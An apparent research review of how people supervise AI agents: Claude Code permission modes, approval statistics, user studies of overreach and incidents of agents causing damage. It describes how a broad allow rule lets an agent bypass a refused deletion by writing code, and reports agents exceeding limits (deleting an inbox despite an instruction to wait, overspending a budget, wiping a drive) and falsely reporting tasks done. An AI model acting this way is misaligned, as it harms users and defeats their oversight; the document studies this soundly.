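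Practice seems to matter more than which group a person belongs to. Fawzy and colleagues found that a person's group no longer predicted whether they checked their code once the analysis accounted for how long they had been vibe coding and their weekly hours of vibe coding and of coding without AI. People who did more coding without AI checked more often and were less likely to respond to an error by prompting again. None of these factors clearly predicted who gave up.

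The groups were also not sharply distinct. Only 46% of the non-developers said they never coded without AI, which implies that more than half did some coding of their own. The researchers could compare 96 people's answers with a screening survey from four weeks earlier, and 25 of them had put themselves in a different group then. Most non-developers used ChatGPT and few used Claude or Cursor, so many were probably describing a chatbot rather than a coding agent.

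People may also overstate how careful they are. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* examined what users did in chat conversations. When Claude produced something such as code or a document, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. These figures may understate how much users checked, because a close reading of the finished document would not appear in the chat.

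In an earlier study, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well people find mistakes when they do try. They showed eight analyses of a television company's sales data to ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. The participants saw a plain-language account of the code's methods and results instead of the code itself. The researchers had checked this account against the code. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

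The participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. For example, the AI was asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000, and only half of the participants noticed. Most also missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which someone in marketing could be expected to think of. They could handle some technical material, since nearly three quarters of the flaws they found involved it. But they often judged an approach by whether it sounded sensible, without examining its steps.

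Virk and Liu then gave 18 other professionals new analyses laid out as clear steps. Eight of the nine who saw the pricing task in this form noticed the problem, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternative methods for each step. Both samples were small, and the model, Llama 3.1, is now old. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but people would be no better at spotting the ones that remain.

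People who know agents well miss errors too. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant ordering food believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket, but the basket contained only two.

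The researchers later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

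## How much do users let their agents do without asking?

Many people who use Claude Code let it act with few or no permission prompts, and the heaviest users do so more often. Anthropic's figures cover all Claude Code users, who overwhelmingly use it for software engineering, so the figures describe programmers better than office workers or hobbyists. By contrast, in a small study of students new to agents, participants wanted to approve an email before the agent sent it, even though sending it was part of the task.

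### The settings in order of freedom

Claude Code users can choose how often it stops for approval. The table lists its settings from strictest to loosest, based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and shows what the owner of the 140 receipts would probably see under each. In these examples, the owner has connected an email account and has not turned on the sandbox.

| Setting | What runs without a prompt | What the owner of the receipts would see |
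|---|---|---|
| Planning only (Plan mode) | Reading files and exploring the folder | A written plan for the spreadsheet, folders and duplicates, with no changes until the owner approves it |
| Approval of each action (Manual mode) | Reading files | Prompts to install code, save the script, run it, make folders, move receipts, delete duplicates and send the email |
| Automatic file edits (Accept Edits mode) | Reading, editing and common file commands inside the folder | Prompts to install code, run the script and send the email, but none before the agent moves or deletes receipts |
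| Allow rules | Reading files, plus whatever the saved rules cover | With a rule for `python3 *`, the same prompts as in Manual mode except the one to run the script |
| Automated review (auto mode) | Whatever the second model allows | Usually no prompts, but a notification if the second model blocks something, such as the deletion |
| Bypass mode | Almost everything | No prompts, only the finished spreadsheet, the tidied folder and a sent email |

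A cautious user can move to a much looser setting with one choice. According to Anthropic, when a plan is ready, the user can have Claude Code carry it out in auto mode, carry it out with manual approval of each edit, or keep planning. A user who picks auto mode may not have to approve anything after the plan. Pressing Shift+Tab, the usual way to switch modes, also approves the plan if these options are on the screen.

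The prompts in Manual mode also let users reduce how often they are asked. In an example from Anthropic, a user prompted about a command that runs tests can approve it, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a "don't ask again" approval for a command is permanent in that project folder, while one for file edits ends with the session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), an overview of approval designs, concludes that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do.

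### Why a Python rule allows almost anything

An allow rule checks the text of a command, not what the command will do. The asterisk in `python3 *` makes the rule cover every command that starts with `python3`. A Python program runs with the user's access, so it could delete receipts, read the tax folder or upload files. Since the agent writes the programs, this one rule lets it do nearly anything.

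Suppose the owner has saved this rule and then refuses the command `rm Receipts/*copy*`. The agent could write a short Python program that deletes the same files, and the rule would let that program run without a prompt. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are designed to try other routes after a user refuses a request. In Manual mode, the owner would normally see a prompt before the agent saved a new program file, but the agent could avoid that prompt by putting the code directly in the Python command.

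A rule that forbids access to the tax folder would not solve the problem. Anthropic warns that such rules do not apply to a Python program that opens files itself, and recommends the sandbox for blocking all programs from a folder. A rule that allows only `python3 make_sheet.py` is narrower, but it specifies only the program's name, so it still applies if the agent rewrites the file.

One-off approvals have the same weakness, because the prompt names the program without showing its code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed choice. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so the counts don't measure how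 common automatic approval is among users in general.

Auto mode can be stricter than a broad allow rule, even though it comes lower in the table. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules such as `python3 *` and sends those commands to the second model for review. It restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode.

In auto mode, the owner of the receipts would probably see no prompts for the script or the new folders. The deletion is harder to predict because, by default, Anthropic has the second model block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session but allow ordinary file operations in the working folder. If the model blocks actions three times in a row, or 20 times in total, the permission prompts return. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, so the agent might guess which of two similar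 receipts is the duplicate.

In bypass mode, only a few actions trigger a prompt, such as a command recognised as deleting the user's entire home folder. The first time users start a session in this mode, they see a warning and are asked to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Once they accept, the warning does not appear in later sessions. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot damage the user's own system. OpenAI's Codex has similar settings, called Auto-review and Full Access.

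### Trust or habit?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning the user approved no actions by hand. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working, interrupting about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

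Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned when it needs correcting. On this reading, experienced users are still monitoring the agent, and their trust in it is justified.

The other possibility is habituation, in which people stop reading prompts because almost every earlier one was harmless. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that they became less careful as they got used to the agent. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and under deadline pressure some did not review the action at all. According to the study, repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. People might also turn on auto-approval because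 they are tired of clicking.

The rise in interruptions is fairly weak evidence that users actively monitor their agents. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns finish without interrupting, and Anthropic's charts show auto-approval and interruptions separately, so the people who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

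The rise in auto-approval has other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have changed the settings once they learned how. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it had averaged about five a day. Occasional users don't appear at that end of the chart, so part of the rise could be because heavy users auto-approved more from the start, without any individual changing their habits.

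To tell justified trust from habituation, researchers would need to know whether users intervene more when an action is dangerous. Users who actively monitor the agent should interrupt most often when it is about to do damage, and return to manual approval for riskier work, such as changes to a folder with no backup. Habituated users would let harmful and harmless actions through at similar rates, and answer prompts faster as a session went on, even when a command was unusual. Following the same people from their first session would show whether individuals change. Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 testers points towards habituation, but it tested people answering prompts rather than watching an agent work.

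Monitoring also takes more time as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, long enough that a user might leave the agent unattended.

Active monitoring may not work for non-specialists, even if it works for programmers. Anthropic says software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. It expects the shift towards monitoring to be slower, or to take a different form, where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it.

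### What the June 2026 figures cover

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives more figures on approvals and settings. The settings data date from June. The figures measure different things, so they cannot be added together or compared directly.

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
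| Active command-line users who had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts without reviewing them. But users who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the actions were safe. In the February study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface appeared to be irreversible. This suggests that dangerous requests are rare, although those actions were not the same ones that trigger prompts in Claude Code.

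The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to disagree with the agent. However, rejecting a plan often means asking for a better one, so it is not directly comparable with refusing a dangerous command. Plans may also be easier to judge than commands. The owner of the receipts could object to a plan to "delete every file with 'copy' in its name", but might not understand the command that does it.

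Anthropic reports that 5% of users have rules that allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with allow rules. If they cover all active command-line users, almost everyone who created a rule created a very broad one. If they cover only those with rules, about 24% of active command-line users had one that broad. Either way, a large group had removed most of the protection that prompts provide for shell commands. The share of users with a hand-made rule was also growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

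The 25% figure is a share of sessions, not of users, so someone who starts ten sessions a day in bypass mode affects it far more than someone who starts one a week. Anthropic published all these numbers in an article arguing that auto mode is safer than manual approval, so it had a reason to choose figures that make manual approval look bad.

The figures cover Claude Code users in general and don't separate out non-specialists. The allow-rule figure covers only people who use the command line, which many newcomers avoid. Non-specialists could be more cautious than these users or less. Someone who has never edited a settings file is unlikely to write an allow rule for Python, but might well click "don't ask again" to make the prompts stop.

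The June figures are also from when Claude Code users started with manual approval and had to opt in to a looser setting. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set a different default. It later extended this to all plans, and in late October it planned to make auto mode the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. New users who never change their settings may now see few approval prompts from the first day.

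### What people say they want

For *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. The students had used chatbots, and some had tried tools that act on a user's behalf, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. They worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average ratings.

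| Task | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

The students wanted approval mainly for the email, which the agent sent without showing it to them first. All 20 raised this in their comments. One admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought a person should have been able to review it, in case they wanted to add or remove something. The students gave the assignment check the lowest score for wanting approval, although a mistake there could have led someone to submit the wrong file for a grade. The agent only recommended a file, so they could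 check its answer before acting on it.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action because they would not have authorised it, even if the agent did it well. In a milder case, from the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them. The email is a less clear example of unauthorised action, since the instructions told students to have the agent draft and send it. Even after instructing the agent at the start, they seem to have wanted a chance to change their minds just before it sent the email.

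The email also received the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have come from the quality of the message. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected the ratings. This version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview, so another agent might have received different ratings. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to want at least as much confirmation, but did not test this.

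People who chose to use OpenClaw express more enthusiasm in their posts for giving it freedom. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 73,093 Reddit posts and comments from the first four months of 2026 in which people described using the agent. A language model labelled what mattered to the writer in each post and whether the agent had provided it. One researcher then read 240 extracts closely, and in some of them users were expanding the agent's access. One person with no coding knowledge wanted it to open programs and search the web, and another was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

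Users also described setting limits, but they preferred to do this before the agent started rather than be asked for permission during a task. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Another had a fixed rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". A user whose computer kept asking for permission to do things they had already requested took this as a sign that they had set it up wrong.

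The labelled posts also suggest that supervision is unpopular. The agent had provided what the writer cared about in 76.1% of posts where the main result was time saved or lost, compared with 29.4% where it was the effort of watching and checking the agent. But Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, and early adopters who write on Reddit are probably more enthusiastic than most users. The extracts show that some people widened the agent's access, but they can't be used to estimate how many did.

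The students wanted the agent to ask before sending an email and cared much less about prompts for other tasks, but in Anthropic's data, a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in a mode with almost no prompts. Part of the difference may be that the students were in their first 45 minutes with an agent, while the Claude Code users work with one every day. But someone who wants to approve only emails would also find Manual mode frustrating, because it asks them to approve new folders too. If they switch to bypass mode to avoid those prompts, they also lose the prompt before an email.

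Few products make it easy to choose something in between. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that often the only alternative to repeated prompts was an automated reviewer that users may have little or no control over. Claude Code has an option close to what the students wanted. Users can add an "ask" rule for one tool, such as the one that sends email, and Anthropic says Claude Code will then prompt them before using that tool, even in bypass mode. But users have to know that these rules exist and which tool to name.

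A permission set in advance may not fit a later context, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out. The owner of the receipts might welcome the rule when it prompts them before the spreadsheet goes to the bookkeeper. If they later ask the agent to send 40 payment reminders, the same rule could produce 40 prompts, and they might delete it.

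## Do people notice a harmful action when asked to approve it?

When a dangerous command appears in the middle of other work, most people approve it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 910 of 1,053 paid testers approved one. People refuse far more often when their only job is to judge an assistant's requests and the requests are in plain language, but even then they approve many actions that go beyond the task.

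### A dangerous command among routine ones

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than in their own projects. According to Anthropic, the testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

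Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
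| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%) would have been stopped, only 0.6 percentage points more than with auto mode alone. The testers added little partly because they refused so few commands, and partly because they refused a smaller share of the commands that auto mode allowed (5.2%) than of those it blocked (14.6%). The harmful commands that auto mode missed were therefore probably harder for people to recognise as well.

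This calculation assumes that testers would have behaved the same way with auto mode running. With fewer prompts, they might have read each one more carefully, or assumed the model had already caught anything serious. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

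Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline could be due to habituation, where people stop expecting trouble, or approval fatigue, where answering so many prompts wears them out. A break might help with fatigue but would probably do less for habituation.

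Both problems are older than coding agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study in which people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought, and a 2012 study in which few people read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. A 2013 study of security warnings found that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design.

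The fall from 17% to 5% may overstate the effect of repeated prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts faster and may be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so some of the fall could come from a higher share of careless testers in the later results.

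### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers were specialists. Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers, and its chart caption, which Willison transcribed, describes them as "paid developers". Most could presumably have understood the command if they had read it. The experiment cannot show whether someone who can't read commands would do even worse or would refuse anything unfamiliar.

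The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Approving a command that wipes a test computer is a much smaller mistake than approving the deletion of a folder of family photographs, and a tester who wanted to finish the session had little reason to stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of the software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

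Anthropic paid for the study and sells the automated review that did better in the comparison. Its article does not list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless ones the testers and auto mode would have stopped. That number matters because a reviewer that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones and still be useless. These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands in their own work. But they would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points between the testers and auto mode.

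### Judging an assistant's requests in plain language

People who worked outside the software industry did much better in a simulation that Ting Yan ran in the same month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people in the United States supervised an assistant through one imaginary day. They received $10 each and took about 11 minutes on average.

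The assistant sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. It proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach. For example, the assistant proposed reading the user's recent bank transactions, which nobody had asked it to do. The screen described each action in ordinary words, including the recipient, amount or data involved, and showed the tool's technical name only if the participant clicked for more information.

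Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in that group. In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

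The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt for it.

| Overreach action | Prompt for every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
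| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who were asked to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreach but allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so they were clearly telling the two apart. Excluding the airport call, which most people probably saw as helpful, lowers their approval rate for overreach from about 40% to 32% (66 of 204 requests).

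Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant could have noticed that nobody had asked for travel insurance and decided it was worth $12. Yan counted an action as overreach if it fell outside the assigned task, whether or not the participant wanted it. The 40.3% therefore measures how often people let the assistant exceed its task, and the share who failed to notice could be much lower.

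In the second design, the model flagged every case of overreach, but users approved nearly half of them. These participants knew the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of, so a prompt was itself a sign that something might be wrong. Yet they approved slightly more overreach than people who were prompted about every action. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, can itself block an action.

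### Why "ask" gave so little protection

People who wrote their own rules mostly put off deciding what to allow. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule blocks an action only if the user rejects it when asked, and participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions (66.8%) they were asked about.

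That rate leaves out actions covered by "never" rules, and people who chose "never" might also have refused more of the prompts. But this does not explain the difference, because the gap remains when the actions that the rules decided automatically are included. The assistant then carried out 148 of 245 overreach actions (60.4%), about 20 percentage points more than with a prompt for every action. More than half of the people in the group with rules joined after random assignment had ended, but Yan found a similar gap among those who joined before. The difference between the rules and the model-review design was less certain and could have been due to chance.

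The rules for private information show the problem best. Both actions in this category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they could not have known which requests would come, but 17 of the 23 then approved the assistant's request to read their private messages.

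Participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the simulated day began, everyone answered questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" to an action, had set an "ask" rule for its category and later saw a prompt for it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

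Yan's data cannot show why people approved more under their own rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, so anything that still reached a prompt was probably acceptable. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, even though much more of the assistant's overreach succeeded under one of them. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but total time, including the time spent writing the rules, did not differ reliably.

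The same limitation applies to Claude Code's "ask" rules. With such a rule for the email tool, the owner of the receipts could stop an email to the wrong bookkeeper, but only if they looked at the address before approving the message.

### Why people did better in Yan's study

The people outside the software industry refused about 60% of the requests that overreached, mostly in mild ways, while the paid developers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. No experiment has isolated the reasons for this difference, and the studies differ in many ways, so any explanation is an inference. Yan's participants saw fewer prompts, read descriptions in plain language and had only to supervise. They also had good reason to refuse more than a third of the requests.

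The small number of prompts probably explains only a little of the difference. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

Clear descriptions seem to matter more. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and asked to send it to the auditor. The recipient was correct and the file name was ordinary, so a prompt describing only the final step would give no sign of a problem. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

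| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

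Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The sentence stating the effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, the difference from the log could be due to chance. Neither of the two fullest versions worked well when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with each.

Better prompts also take longer to read. The version with the sentence took about 17 seconds more per decision than the short description, which would add 28 minutes over 100 prompts. People who already find prompts tiring might approve them without reading or turn them off.

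The prompt's wording cannot explain the whole difference, however. Even with the least informative prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The volunteers had no other work to do, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

A browser game gives further evidence that it matters whether people are looking for threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes the game, in which players had to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. They saw the raw commands, as a user of Claude Code would. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer.

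The players knew it was a test, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Many players were probably programmers, since the game attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with them. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Wauters points out that threats are rare in everyday work. A person who refused more than one in five safe commands would soon find the agent unusable.

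People seem to notice very little when they are absorbed in their own task. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6% of people noticed anything wrong with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and that technical professionals did no better than others.

Yan's participants therefore probably did better mainly because they were looking for requests to refuse. In Yan's study, Hossain's study and the game, participants only had to judge requests, and between a third and a half of the requests were bad. Because these two conditions always occurred together, the results can't show which matters more. Neither condition holds in ordinary use of a coding agent. Most requests are harmless, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, and the user is trying to get something else done.

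Plain descriptions are likely to matter more for non-specialists than for programmers, because someone who cannot read a command such as `rm Receipts/*copy*` gains nothing from paying attention to it. They could decide in seconds if the prompt listed the files and showed that the deletion would bypass the Trash. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that prompts usually omit this information, because they show the command rather than its effect on the user's files.

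### What programmers check and what they cannot see

Programmers can read the commands, but many say they don't look at them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey covered seven types of action, including reading passwords and other secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to the internet. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of these types without close review.

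Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were not much more careful about approving its actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A careful review of the finished code might not reveal that the agent had deleted a file or read a password while writing it.

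Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in each file, were more careful about approving four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but people who read diffs may also be more careful in general.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that a warning or a training course would be enough to make people read approval prompts, though it does not mean that learning about incidents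 makes people careless.

The survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* found a similar mixture. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. That is hard to reconcile with the 86% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command. The testers may have cared less about a test environment than about their own computers. Survey respondents may also have described what they mean to do rather than what they do when busy.

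Even a practitioner who reads every permission prompt sees only part of what the agent does. In one study, researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 in total. Although 73.0% of survey respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee described approving an action and then finding that the agent had done something different from what they expected. Another could not tell what instructions an agent had given to the helper agents it started. A third found individual permission messages clear but lost track of the agent's work once permissions were bypassed.

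Of the respondents who answered the permission questions, 57.9% wanted lasting information or logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. But 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much text. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

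Skill makes more difference when people are checking finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. Beginners found and fixed 17% of these faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no clear difference. Only six participants were beginners, and all six could write simple programs, so the study did not include anyone with no programming knowledge.

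Confidence was a poor guide to whether someone had missed a fault. In 79% of the tasks where participants failed to fix the hidden fault, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair, so spending longer on the other tasks would not necessarily have helped.

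Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Each participant also had two tasks in which the automatic checks failed and a message described the problem. When a task with a hidden fault came right after one of these failures, participants fixed the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The numbers are small and some tasks were harder than others, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If one success is enough to make people less careful, a user who has seen weeks of harmless prompts is unlikely to be careful when a dangerous one appears.

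## What damage do agents do by mistake or by exceeding the request?

Agents have, with no attacker involved, deleted family photographs, hundreds of emails and years of a website's records. In the best-known cases, the user had asked for something ordinary, such as tidying a folder, and found out too late to prevent the deletion.

### How an ordinary request leads to harm

Sometimes the agent misreads the request. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that decided to email a user's landlord when the user had only been complaining. The tests also included vague wording, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user had not approved. An agent could take that as an order to send the draft when it should ask first.

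An agent can also understand the request but misjudge what an action will affect. In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore describes a programmer's complaint that one of Google's agents had wiped a hard drive when it was supposed to delete a file cache. Clearer wording would not have prevented this, because the request was already clear.

In other cases the agent understands the goal but takes a step that nobody authorised. In one of the simulated errands, shipping costs pushed a purchase over the budget the user had set. The language model, which had minimal instructions, could see the total but paid anyway and mentioned the extra cost afterwards.

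These problems often occur together, but they call for different protections. A more precise request can prevent a misreading, and a list of the files an agent is about to delete can expose a misjudged deletion. Neither measure does much to stop an agent from exceeding a limit it has been given.

Users may not learn of any of this if the agent's final message is wrong. Olieslagers and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which OpenClaw agents reported tasks as done when the state of the system showed otherwise. In Olieslagers and colleagues' own tests, a model offered to remind the user about a decision but never set the reminder. Nothing in the agent's basic working cycle checks whether the final message is true. The owner of the 140 receipts, for example, might delete the originals if an agent wrongly said it had copied them to another drive.

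### An inbox deleted despite an instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She ended the request with "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent ran on a Mac mini and had enough access to delete mail. It had worked well for weeks in a test inbox.

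When Yue connected the agent to the real inbox, it began deleting messages without asking. Yue posted screenshots of the messages ordering it to stop, which Krebs on Security (2026) described as frantic. The orders, sent from a phone, did not work, and Yue had to run to the Mac mini to stop the agent, which by then had deleted more than 200 emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later sent an apology and a promise that it would not happen again.

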